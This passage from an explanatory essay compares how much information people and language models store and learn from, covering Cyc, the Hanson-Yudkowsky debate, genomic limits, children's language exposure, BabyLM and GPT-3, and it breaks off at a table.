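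Language seems to take up only a small part of the total. Mollica and Piantadosi, in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (2019), estimated how much information an adult English speaker has to store about 40,000 words. Their best guess was about 12 million bits for the meanings and 400,000 for the sounds. They put grammar at about 700 bits, based on how many ways of parsing sample sentences a learner must rule out. The estimate for meanings is very uncertain, with a lower figure about a twentieth of the best guess and an upper figure more than three times as large. Still, the best guess for a whole language is close to the 1.8 megabytes that 300,000 chess chunks would need.

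People also act slowly. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Zheng and Meister estimated that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion. A fast typist, for example, produces about ten characters per second, and each carries only about one bit because English is very predictable. If a person stored 10 bits per second through every waking hour for 70 years and forgot nothing, the total would be 1.8 gigabytes. This isn't a strict upper limit, because people may learn things that never affect what they do, but it suggests that Landauer's figure is not absurdly low.

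### Two bits per parameter

Researchers can measure a language model's memory more directly than a person's, because they control all its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people, with made-up birthdays, universities and employers, then worked out how many bits of this information the models could reproduce. The models stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared about a thousand times in training. When each fact appeared a hundred times, they stored only about half as much, whereas a person can often remember someone's employer after hearing it once.

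Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation using random data, which has no patterns and so can be predicted only by memorising it. They trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, and found that memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. With larger sets of real text, the models memorised until they were full, then began to generalise, and the amount they had memorised about particular passages fell. This fits Karpathy's suggestion about the benefits of a poor memory, although in these experiments the pressure to generalise came from having more data than the model could hold.

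A newer measurement is much lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for small networks that had to memorise random labels. The smallest stored only about 4,900 bits in total. The paper presents these results as amounts the networks stored, not as upper limits, so they don't contradict the higher figures. They do suggest that the number of bits stored per parameter depends on the kind of data and on how researchers train and test the network.

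A model with a trillion parameters would hold 250 gigabytes at two bits per parameter and 450 gigabytes at 3.6 bits, which is 2,000 to 3,600 times Landauer's estimate for a person. Even at 0.8 bits per parameter, it would hold 100 gigabytes, or 800 times his estimate. The leading models probably have several trillion parameters.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3 can store only about 0.017 bits per token of its training text, roughly a quarter of Patel's figure. Karpathy's imagined "cognitive core", with a billion parameters, could hold 250 to 450 megabytes, two to four times what Landauer thought a person remembers. A core that is small for a language model could therefore still have ample knowledge by human standards.

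All these comparisons are between different kinds of quantities. The figures for models describe how much they can hold when researchers fill them with facts or random data, while Landauer estimated how much people actually hold, and nobody has measured the most a person could hold. A model trained on ordinary text also uses some of its capacity for grammar and for procedures such as arithmetic, so it will hold less than 450 gigabytes of facts. The researchers also measured only models far smaller than a trillion parameters.

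The human figures are also incomplete, because memory tests detect only the knowledge they test for, and Landauer's covered mostly words and pictures. They measure little of what people know about how to ride a bicycle or recognise a voice, and such skills may take far more bits than facts do. The number of bits also depends on what the learner already knows. Someone who knows that most birds fly needs almost no extra information to remember that robins do, but needs more to remember that penguins don't.

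A trillion-parameter model very likely has room for more separate facts than a person knows, since the ratio would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds for the two to be equal. It is much less certain that people have learned less in total. The brain's closest equivalent to parameters is its synapses, the connections between neurons, and it has something like 100 trillion of them. At one bit each, they could hold 12.5 terabytes, which is 100,000 times Landauer's estimate and 28 to 50 times the estimates for the model. Landauer noticed this gap between what the brain could hold and what people seem to remember, and speculated that the spare capacity lets people retrieve facts so flexibly and creatively.

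## Cyc: building intelligence from hand-entered knowledge

Alan Turing considered two ways of giving a machine what an adult knows. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he guessed that a program able to pass for a person in typed conversation would need about a billion bits. Landauer later reached the same figure for human memory by a different method. Turing could write about a thousand bits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people could write the whole program in fifty years if they discarded nothing.

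Turing wanted a quicker method than programming an adult mind by hand, so he proposed building a machine with the mind of a child and educating it. He presumed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He thought rewards and punishments alone would teach the machine too slowly, because each conveys so little information, so it would also need a language in which people could tell it things.

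In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc (from "encyclopedia"), a project that employed people to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer one statement at a time.

Lenat had first tried to build a program that could learn. EURISKO searched for useful rules of thumb and could revise the rules that guided its own search. It designed fleets that won a national tournament of a space-war game two years in a row. But like one of his earlier programs, EURISKO soon stopped finding anything new, and Lenat concluded that it had stalled because it knew too little.

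Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, turned this into a general claim in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). Their knowledge principle holds that a program performs a task well mainly because of the specific knowledge it can use. Expert systems, which applied rules collected from specialists, were good evidence for the principle within their narrow fields. Outside those fields they made absurd mistakes. Lenat liked to say that a medical program might diagnose a rusty car with measles. People avoid such mistakes by falling back on general knowledge, which Cyc was meant to supply.

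Lenat also thought that the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. This fits evidence from chess, where masters learned new positions from real games about ten times as fast as club players.

### How an assertion works

Lenat (1995) gave examples of the facts Cyc needed. You have to be awake to eat. You can't remember events that haven't happened yet. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Encyclopedia writers leave such facts out because they assume every reader knows them. Lenat wanted Cyc to have about a million more of them.

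Cyc's staff wrote each assertion in a formal language based on logic. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a case in which Cyc helped to flag possible insider dealing because two people had once sat next to each other at work. In simplified notation, the rule behind it would look like this:

`(implies (satNextTo ?X ?Y) (knows ?X ?Y))`

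The question marks indicate variables that can stand for anyone. Suppose an old organisational chart supplies the fact `(satNextTo Ann Bob)`. Cyc's inference engine, the part of the program that draws conclusions, matches this fact to the first half of the rule, replaces ?X with Ann and ?Y with Bob, and adds `(knows Ann Bob)`. Other rules can then use the new fact. If Ann knew about a merger and Bob bought shares the day before the announcement, a rule about confidential information could flag the trade for an investigator.

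Most common-sense rules have exceptions, so Cyc treated many assertions as true by default and let more specific ones override them. It also divided its knowledge into contexts, so that it could store statements that would contradict each other in a single list. For example, vampires don't exist in the real world, but Dracula is a vampire in Bram Stoker's novel.

### Two thousand years of work

Lenat planned for about a decade of entering knowledge by hand. He predicted that Cyc would then know enough to learn by reading ordinary text, and eventually by running its own experiments. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. That comes to roughly $7 per assertion. Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough, but it never came. Liu found no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence, and says the company's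 secrecy and isolation made things worse.

Cyc found paying customers, and it had one advantage over neural networks in that users can check every step behind its conclusions. But it never became the self-educating system Lenat had promised.

A rough calculation suggests that Cyc did not simply have too little content. It had about 40,000 kinds of relation and 1.5 million terms, so picking out one relation takes about 15 bits and each term about 20.5. A simple assertion that links two terms takes about 56 bits, and 30 million of them take 1.7 billion bits, or 210 megabytes. This is more than Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers, and more than the billion bits that Turing thought sixty people could write in fifty years. Cyc's 2,000 person-years of work is also not far short of the 3,000 that Turing allowed.

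Bits are a crude measure, and Cyc lacked most of what people learn by seeing and doing. But if Landauer was even roughly right, a system can contain about as much information as a person recalls and still be unable to learn from a newspaper. So stored content, at least in this form, isn't enough for general AI, though Cyc doesn't show whether it is necessary.

### Content against architecture

The economist Robin Hanson still thought Cyc was a reasonable bet in 2008. His blog post "I Heart Cyc" was part of a long argument with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for a scenario in which one AI system improves itself so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world within weeks. Yudkowsky thought this was likely, while Hanson thought it was very unlikely. Much of their disagreement was about whether a few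 clever ideas could replace a huge stock of accumulated knowledge.

Both men used "architecture" to mean the basic design of a mind, especially the part that lets it learn. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence came mainly from a few deep insights about this design, and guessed that researchers needed about ten more. His standard example was the Bayesian network, a method for representing how things cause or predict one another and updating beliefs as evidence comes in. He thought a system with the right architecture could collect most of its content itself.

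Hanson used "content" for the many smaller pieces inside the design, including facts, routines, strategies and even inborn assumptions about which patterns deserve attention. His meaning is broader than stored content, which a learner has to acquire. He compared a mind to New York, which is valuable because of the people there and the thousands of particular things they do. A new city in the desert with a better street plan would attract few residents.

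Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed sharply about why EURISKO stalled. Yudkowsky, who admired it more than Cyc, thought it stalled because its ability to improve itself was still very weak. Hanson pointed out that its own inventor blamed a lack of knowledge. One program is not enough evidence to settle which of them was right.

Yudkowsky thought that Cyc didn't really know anything, and that its apparent knowledge came from people reading its labels. As a test, he proposed replacing all the English names in a system with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Kasparov, would play exactly as well. In Cyc, "Paris" would become something like "G4071", and he thought hardly anything would be left beyond some logic and perhaps counting.

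Hanson replied that a person would fail too, because nobody can hold a conversation if every word turns into a random symbol. His reply looks better now than it did in 2008. A language model receives arbitrary numbers that stand for tokens, and it learns how to use them from the patterns in which they occur. Shuffling the numbers before training would change nothing important. Cyc's main problem therefore can't have been a lack of meaningful labels, though it may have been a lack of ways to learn what the labels referred to.

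They also disagreed about chimpanzees. Yudkowsky noted that chimpanzees have nearly the same brain areas as people and share about 95 percent of our DNA, but cannot do science however much they learn. He concluded that a small change in architecture can make an enormous difference. Hanson thought the change had mattered because it let people pass on what they learned, so that each generation began with more content than the last. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for individual chimpanzees, since growing up among people doesn't turn them into scientists. But a human brain without any culture wouldn't produce much science either.

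By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc still learned slowly and that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. He continued to think that content in general mattered most.

### AlphaGo Zero and the later scorecards

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. It had a simpler design than earlier versions, which had learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and learned by playing against itself, and it reached a superhuman level after three days, as MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) notes.

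Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero's success as support for his side of the debate. People had spent centuries working out Go openings and tactics, and DeepMind discarded all of that and still produced a better player. In his view, the need for accumulated human knowledge had not been much of a barrier to rapid progress in Go.

Hanson answered that he had always expected some simple, general tools to do very well on particular tasks. Programs for sorting lists, for example, had been superhuman for decades. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, and doubted that a handful of them would be enough for the whole range of work people do. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records a similar view, that intelligence depends on many tools, most of them not fully general.

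Both had a point, but AlphaGo Zero still needed content. It played about 4.9 million games against itself in those three days, far more than any person could play in a lifetime, and stored what it learned in its parameters. Self-play could replace human content because a computer can generate endless games of Go and determine who won each one. Nobody can generate experience of medicine or office politics so easily. DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II, in which players can't see the whole map, began by imitating human players.

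Some fifteen years after the debate began, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, scored the two men's predictions. It found Yudkowsky clearly right that Cyc was a dead end, and Hanson right that AI designs would become more alike and that computing power would matter a great deal. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had suggested that a well-designed mind of roughly human ability might run on an ordinary desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996. The essay did not pick a winner on whether content or architecture matters more, because neither man had been clear enough about what he expected.

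Several readers disagreed with the scoring. One thought the essay misread Hanson by treating a language model's dependence on human text as support for him. This reader argued that Hanson admired Cyc because he expected each skill to need a lot of custom engineering, so he should have expected a simple network trained to predict text to fail. Another reader agreed with Hanson about human content but with Yudkowsky about very general architectures.

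The first reader has good evidence. In 2008 Hanson wrote that getting human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into "the right math-inspired architecture is pure fantasy". The method he dismissed is uncomfortably close to pretraining. But Yudkowsky can't claim to have predicted language models either. The essay found no clear prediction of this kind from him in the debate. He has since said that Hanson didn't expect anything like GPT-3 to exist, and that it turned out simpler and more general than even Yudkowsky himself had argued for. In a later exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky called GPT-3 some evidence for Amodei's faith in scaling, but not enough to convince him that a vastly larger version would match people.

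### Short programs with huge contents

The argument is easier to settle if we separate the learning program from what it learns. Issawiki's *Architecture*, a glossary page on AI safety, suggests this distinction. An algorithm can be very simple at the top level and still discover something complicated and detailed.

A language model can be much larger than the program that trains it. Karpathy's nanoGPT program has about 600 lines of code, which take up about 30 kilobytes, and it can train a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The program relies on large software libraries for the arithmetic, but those libraries contain nothing about Paris or peanut butter. The network it trains has 124 million parameters, which fill about 250 megabytes at two bytes each. The leading models have trillions of parameters.

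Yudkowsky was right that a compact learning procedure could gather content far better than people could type it in. In 2011 he imagined that an AI would get most of its knowledge from the internet. Hanson was also right that the system would need an enormous amount of content and would have to inherit much of it from people. In 2008 he had told Yudkowsky that an AI must "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

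Language models picked up a good deal of common sense from text that seldom states it outright, so Lenat was wrong to think that a machine needed a large body of common sense before it could learn from text. For example, a model can learn that sleeping people don't eat from millions of stories in which people wake up and then have breakfast, without an encyclopedia that says so.

This is good evidence for a version of the data claim. The only systems that have acquired broad common sense did it by absorbing far more information than Cyc's staff could ever have entered. It doesn't follow that every learner needs as much, and Yudkowsky could still say a better architecture would need less. People are the obvious example of a learner that needs less, unless they are born with a lot of content.

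### How much a newborn inherits

Hanson said that a baby has a good architecture but also a lot of genetically encoded information about which patterns to expect. Yudkowsky agreed that a learner must start with something, such as a way of changing its beliefs in response to evidence, but he thought an AI would need less than a baby has.

The size of the genome limits how much information people can inherit through it. Human DNA has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to store, so the total is 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. People often quote 3 gigabytes because a computer file that spells out the sequence uses one byte for each letter.

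Even 750 megabytes overstates the information available for building the brain, because the genome also has to build the liver, the immune system and the rest of the body, and much of it probably does nothing useful. If Yudkowsky is right that at least 90 percent is junk, no more than 75 megabytes remain for the entire body. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay critical of the AI industry, points out that even a small language model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 12 gigabytes. At about two bits of stored facts per parameter, a model with five trillion parameters could hold 1,250 gigabytes, nearly 1,700 times as much as the whole genome.

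So people aren't born with anything like the contents of a trained language model. They may well start with more information than an untrained one, because even 75 megabytes is 2,500 times the size of nanoGPT's code. The important question is what evolution used that space for.

In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals owe most of their behaviour to wiring they are born with rather than to learning. A foal can walk within hours, and a spider hatches ready to hunt. Two closely related species of deer mouse dig differently shaped burrows even when they grow up in a laboratory with no other mice to copy. This view conflicts with Turing's comparison of a child's brain to a mostly blank notebook.

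Yet the genome is too small to list each of the brain's connections. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion connections. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a complete list would need some 3.7 quadrillion bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The genome must instead encode short rules for growing a brain, and he suggests that this favours wiring that works in many situations over wiring that suits only a few.

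Short rules can still exclude many possibilities. Suppose a network layer receives an image of 100 by 100 dots and produces another of the same size. If every output can depend on every input, the layer has 100 million adjustable connections. A programmer can instead specify, in a few lines of code, that each output depends only on a three-by-three patch of the image and that the same nine numbers apply everywhere. This cuts the adjustable numbers from 100 million to nine and builds in a strong prior that nearby dots belong together and that an edge looks the same wherever it appears.

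To test whether inherited rules could carry useful abilities, Koulakov, Zador and colleagues trained a small network to generate the connections of a much larger one, much as a genome specifies a brain (*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, 2024). They compressed some networks by several orders of magnitude, and the larger network still performed almost as well before any training of its own as a fully trained one. On the harder problems, starting from the generated connections also helped with new tasks. Because these were artificial networks doing fairly simple tasks, the result shows only that a small genome could encode strong priors. Experiments with video games suggest that people do rely on such priors.

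Adam Marblestone, another neuroscientist, puts more weight on how evolution shapes what the brain learns. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016), Marblestone, Wayne and Kording proposed that different parts of the brain train themselves towards different goals, and that these goals change as a child grows. For example, babies might learn to recognise hands, which vary enormously in appearance, by starting with a built-in tendency to notice when one moving thing sets another in motion. Hands do this constantly, so the tendency would pick out plenty of examples for a general learning system to study. Evolution would then need to supply only this tendency, and the baby would learn what hands look like from experience.

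Zador's and Marblestone's accounts are compatible, since a brain can inherit both useful wiring and a good set of goals. Either would let people learn from much less data than a language model needs, even if they had acquired no learning strategies, which is a problem for the strategy claim.

Some people describe evolution as a kind of pretraining. Zador thinks that training an artificial network resembles evolution as much as it resembles learning in an individual animal. Evolution and pretraining can both serve as a slow outer loop. But a company can copy all of a trained model's parameters, while parents pass on only their genes, and each child has to learn the rest again. Evolution may have more in common with the decades of research that found good network designs and training rules, since the results of that research also fit into a short program.

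Evolution, too, gathers information very slowly. Yudkowsky gave the example of two parents who have sixteen children, of whom only two survive to reproduce. Selecting one in eight provides 3 bits per generation. He also mentioned two calculated limits on the speed of evolution, one of about one bit per generation and the other higher. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees roughly six million years ago, or about 240,000 generations at 25 years each. At one bit per generation, selection could have added only 30 kilobytes since then. The higher limit would allow more, so this figure is tentative. But it fits with Sutskever's point that evolution had no time to prepare us for mathematics or programming, and it suggests that whatever separates us from chimpanzees is more likely to be a way of learning than a body of knowledge.

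Language is the clearest case of something a child has to get from outside. Genes may help with learning language in general, but they don't store English or Kazakh, because a baby from anywhere can grow up speaking whatever the people nearby speak. The child has to learn all the words from what it hears.

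## Children and language models: how much language each needs

Anyone can make a rough count of the words a child learns from. Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, that comes to:

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words by the age of 18

The low end for a leading language model, 10 trillion tokens, is about 48,000 times the child's total. A figure towards the high end, 300 trillion, is about 1.4 million times the child's total. Counting words instead of tokens would lower both ratios by about a quarter, which hardly matters when the gap is this large.

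Measurements mostly suggest that children hear less than Patel assumes. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, estimate that an American child hears fewer than 100 million words by the start of adolescence. At Patel's rate, a child would hear about 150 million by age 13.

The most detailed recordings come from Princeton University. For *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*, Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2026) put cameras and microphones in 15 homes with new babies and recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day, in most homes for more than two years. In the eight homes they have analysed most fully, the baby was near someone speaking for between 23 and 60 percent of the recorded hours. One of the most talkative households produced about 10 million words a year, not far below Patel's 11.7 million. These counts are rough because they include conversations the baby may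 have ignored, and because two people's transcripts of the same clips differed by about one word in two.

*Brains over Bots* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, includes the popular comparison that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At Patel's rate, a person would hear about 1.1 trillion words in that time. Newer models train on more than that, so the comparison understates the gap for them.

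But the ratio compares how much language children and models receive, which may be very different from how much they need. The leading models also learn programming, law, medicine and dozens of languages, and companies had little reason to use less text while it was easy to get. A four-year-old who speaks in full sentences has heard at most about 47 million words, but hasn't learned those specialist subjects. To find out how much text a model needs just to learn a language, researchers have to train one on about as many words as a child hears.

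### Training on a child's share of text

Wilcox and colleagues organise the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023. It has one track for models trained on 100 million words and another for models trained on 10 million, about a year's worth of speech in a talkative home. The training text includes transcripts of adults talking to children. Within these limits, entrants can use almost any method.

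The grammar tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one small way, such as "The keys on the table are old" and "The keys on the table is old". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. A model that relied only on neighbouring words would tend to fail this example, because the noun next to the verb is singular. Wilcox and colleagues report that some of the best models in 2023 scored only a few percentage points below people on such tests.

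Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences children hear are compatible with many different grammars, so children must be born with something that leads them to the right one. Large language models can't settle the question, because they are trained on thousands of times more sentences than a child hears. Their training data probably even includes linguistics textbooks that discuss the test sentences. The BabyLM models are better evidence because they were trained on a realistic number of words. They had no built-in knowledge of grammar and still learned most of what the tests measure. So a learner can, in principle, do without inborn grammar, although children may still have some.

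The winning models got more out of each sentence. GPT-BERT, the best entry in 2024, was trained both to predict the next word, as other GPT models are, and to fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence. The second method came from BERT, an older Google model, and lets a model use the words on both sides of the gap. The two methods work well on different tasks, and GPT-BERT won both tracks. One of the winning teams in 2023 made extra training examples by recombining sentences from the permitted text, but a similar attempt in 2024 was less successful.

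Many teams taught their models the way schools teach reading, starting with short, simple sentences and moving on to harder ones. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* reports that this didn't seem to produce better models. The one exception came from Suchir Salhan and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, who left the sentences in place and changed which words the model had to fill in. Their program hid only nouns and verbs at first and added other kinds of words later, roughly following theories of how children learn. This improved results in several languages.

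A BabyLM model can also train on the same text many times, while a child hears most sentences once. In the 2025 round, the organisers limited training to ten passes through the text and added a track in which a model could learn by interacting with a teacher model. They added a multilingual track in 2026.

BabyLM models learn little beyond language. In 2024 the organisers added a test of basic knowledge about objects, places and people, and most entries did little better than guessing. No entry comes close to the leading models at conversation, programming or answering questions. Whether the data claim holds therefore depends on what a machine is supposed to learn. A model can learn most of English grammar from 100 million words of text. Most of the trillions of additional words used to train the leading models probably go towards knowledge and skills, which children must get in some other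 way, since they don't hear trillions of words.

### Finding words in speech

Written text also has spaces between words, which give a model help that babies don't get. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) removed this help in *The Richness of Experience*. They used the Princeton recordings of eight children, with 6 to 27 million words for each child, and trained a separate neural network on the speech around each one, in the order it occurred. The networks started with random parameters and no prior training on English.

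The first part of each network learned to sort 20-millisecond units of sound into 512 types. The second part learned to predict the next unit. Once a familiar word has begun, the rest is easy to predict, much as "eleph" leads to "ant". The researchers counted a word as learned when the network had confidently predicted at least 90 percent of it on 15 occasions in different contexts.

The most detailed results are for one child, called Coral. After the equivalent of two years, Coral's network could distinguish 38 of the 39 English speech sounds and had learned thousands of words, including nearly all of the 649 on a standard checklist of early vocabulary. With only 30 percent of each day's recordings, the network learned just 80 words on the checklist, and with 10 percent it learned none.

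Hearing everything once wasn't enough either. At the end of each simulated day, the network replayed a sample of earlier speech, most of it recent, as a rough imitation of what the brain may do during sleep. It needed about 25 to 30 exposures per day in total to learn well. For Coral's network, that meant processing 250 to 300 million words a year, still far fewer than the trillions used to train language models. But a full day's input could last eight hours, and playing it 25 times would take 200 hours. A child's brain would have to replay speech in a highly compressed form or learn much more from each hearing than the network did.

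The networks also matched each child's pace of learning, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers adjusted three settings to fit each child. With the same settings, the networks all learned at almost the same speed, according to a Russian news report on the study, *ИИ прожил два года как ребёнок и не выучил ни слова* (Antipov, 2026). The researchers also made the task easier by replacing the noisy recordings with clean, computer-generated speech.

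Most importantly, the networks learned only what words sound like, so a network that can predict the end of "spoon" has not learned what a spoon is.

### A camera on a child's head

To learn what a word means, a learner has to connect it to something. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore occasionally between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covers about 1 percent of the child's waking hours in that period.

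Their network turned each video frame into one list of numbers and the words spoken at that moment into another. Training made the two lists more alike when the frame and the words came from the same moment and less alike when they didn't. If people say "ball" more often when a ball is in view than at other times, the word and the sight of a ball end up with similar numbers.

Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words* reports that the network then identified objects correctly 62 percent of the time. For each word, it chose among four pictures, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. A model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web did only slightly better on the same test. According to Scientific American, the right kind of data could dramatically narrow the gap between machine and human learning.

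The experiment supports this only for a small set of words. The main test covered 22 kinds of things, all shown in frames from the same child's video. Accuracy fell to about 35 percent on pictures of objects from elsewhere, whereas a two-year-old who knows the word "ball" can recognise balls in other people's houses.

Matching words with pictures also gets harder beyond nouns like "ball". EgoBabyVLM, a 2026 test for models that learn from a baby's view of the world, addresses this problem. Parents talk about toys in another room and what happened yesterday, and they often show what they mean with a glance or a gesture. A model that connects each word to whatever is in view will learn many false connections. Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford University who helped develop the test, concludes that AI needs more than language to learn as babies do.

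Simply adding pictures hasn't helped much so far. The 2024 BabyLM Challenge had a track for models that learned from images as well as text, and The Transmitter reports that no team beat the simple models the organisers supplied for comparison.

### How much do children see?

Children spend all day looking, listening and touching things, so a count of words leaves out most of what they take in. The AI researcher Yann LeCun put a number on this in 2024. The two optic nerves together have about 2 million fibres. He assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes per second and that a child is awake for 16,000 hours in its first four years:

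2 million × 10 bytes × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.15 million gigabytes

He compared this with a language model's training text, which he put at 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 20,000 gigabytes. By this count, a four-year-old has taken in almost 60 times as much data as the model, and a 12-year-old would have taken in about 170 times as much.

A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong revises these numbers. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest that a fibre in the human optic nerve carries about 10 bits per second, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes see mostly the same things, so the second adds perhaps 20 percent. Collections of training text have also grown to as many as 40 trillion tokens. A 12-year-old has been awake for about 200 million seconds, so the new estimate is:

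- the child's eyes: 12 million bits per second × 200 million seconds = 2.4 quadrillion bits
- the model's text: 40 trillion tokens × 4 bits = 160 trillion bits

The child is still ahead, by a factor of 15.

Even this comparison is biased towards the child. The figure of 4 bits per token counts only the information that a good reader couldn't have predicted from the earlier text, while the figure for vision includes much that the child could have predicted, such as another hour of the same kitchen. If we count the text at its full storage size of 16 bits per token, the child's lead shrinks to a factor of about 4. Removing the repetition from the visual signal instead would also shrink the lead, and might put the model ahead.

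Patel thinks all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood may be worth only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. The essay's estimate for vision alone is equivalent to 600 trillion tokens, at 4 bits per token. The figures differ by a factor of thousands, mainly because nobody knows how much of what reaches the eye is useful for learning.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, adds that leading models learn from images as well as text, so a fair comparison would have to include those images in the model's total. He suspects that they would increase it a lot.

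### People born without sight or hearing

Byrnes and Patel both reply to LeCun's argument by saying that people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else. If huge amounts of visual data made people intelligent, blind people should be at a serious disadvantage.

The strength of this reply depends on how much of the brain's input comes from the eyes. Byrnes recalls a figure of over 99 percent, though he hasn't checked it. If he is right, a blind 12-year-old has taken in only about a seventh as many bits as a leading model's training text, so the quantity of sensory data can't explain why people learn so well. The LessWrong essay's guess, however, is that hearing, touch and the other senses together carry about as much as vision. A blind child would then miss only about half of an enormous amount of data, which might not matter much.

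People who are both deaf and blind would be a stronger test, but there is little evidence about them. The most famous example, the American writer Helen Keller, could see and hear until she was 19 months old. Many people who are deafblind from birth have other disabilities with the same cause, so it is hard to tell what being deafblind does by itself.

The reply also leaves open the possibility that people need some sensory experience. A blind child can learn the shape of a cup by holding it and can tell where a dog is by its bark. The senses provide overlapping information about the same objects, so a person can learn through one sense much of what they would have learned through another. A model trained only on text has no other sense to make up for what it lacks. The reply is a good argument against counting bits, but it gives little reason to think that touching and handling things doesn't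 matter.

Patel similarly argues that deaf people who depend on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still have full general intelligence. This may be true for many of them, but a deaf child whose parents sign can see language all day, much as other children hear it. Most deaf children have hearing parents, and those who get little access to either speech or signing in their first years often have lasting difficulties with grammar. So children need plenty of language early in life, whether spoken or signed.

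Byrnes also argues, without counting bits, that sensory experience doesn't explain the gap. If it did, engineers could give a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience in virtual worlds, videos and books, then 30 hours of driving lessons, and it should drive as well as a person. He says that no existing program can do this, and that if one could, someone would already have used it as a far easier way to build a self-driving car.

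The essay's author agrees that some ideas are still missing, but also blames the limited size of the computers that fit in cars. The author gives a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That would still be far more than 30 hours, though the program would not have a childhood's experience to build on.

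### Learning by pointing and asking

The psychologist Caroline Rowland and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2025, arguing that children learn language so quickly because of how they learn rather than how much information they receive. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, where Rowland works, says that children use all their senses together and keep creating new opportunities to learn. They crawl towards new toys, put things in their mouths and point at whatever interests them. Language models mostly receive text that someone else has chosen. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *What children can teach us about building better AI* adds that children ask questions and adjust what they say to what the other person knows.

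Learners who choose their own examples can need much less data. Suppose a child wants to know how wide a cup can be before people call it a bowl, and there are 1,000 possible widths. A child who can ask about any width can start in the middle and rule out half of the remaining widths with each question, finding the boundary in ten questions. A child who only hears adults name containers of random widths might need about a thousand examples to place the boundary as precisely. Few words have such sharp boundaries, and toddlers are not so systematic, but the example shows how an active learner could need only a hundredth of the data.

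In an article on the data gap, Frank (2023) considered a related explanation, that children get much of their language from conversations they take part in, and that adults simplify some of what they say to children. He noted that AI companies had begun to train models on people's reactions to the models' answers, which he thought was probably why ChatGPT responds so appropriately in conversation.

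Rowland's proposal brings together existing research and includes no estimate of how many words active learning saves. Some evidence also suggests that simplified speech matters less than one might expect. Adults in some cultures speak to small children far more than in others, but The Transmitter reports that the children learn to talk at about the same rate. The BabyLM teams that started with easy sentences also had little success. But these results concern the language a learner is given, while Rowland's argument is largely about what the child seeks out.

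If Rowland is right, children have better ways of learning than language models, but that only partly supports the strategy claim. Toddlers learn the habit of naming things by shape, but babies reach for new objects and put them in their mouths long before anyone could have taught them that this helps them learn, so evolution probably supplied much of their curiosity.

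## GPT-3: a way of learning that came from training data

Language models also acquire a way of learning that nobody programs into them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) showed this with GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, whereas earlier models usually needed further training on thousands of examples.

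GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any comparable model before it, and was trained on 300 billion tokens (about 210 billion words), mostly from web pages. That is a thousand times as many words as Patel assumes a person hears and reads by age 18. GPT-3's scores are now out of date, but its successors still learn from their prompts in the same basic way.

### What a few examples can do

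GPT-3's prompt had room for 2,048 tokens, usually enough for 10 to 100 examples. Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3's performance when the prompt contained only an instruction, one example or many examples, without changing the model's parameters. In one task, GPT-3 had to remove stray characters from a word, turning "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession".

| Percentage correct | Instruction only | One example | Many examples |
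|---|---|---|---|
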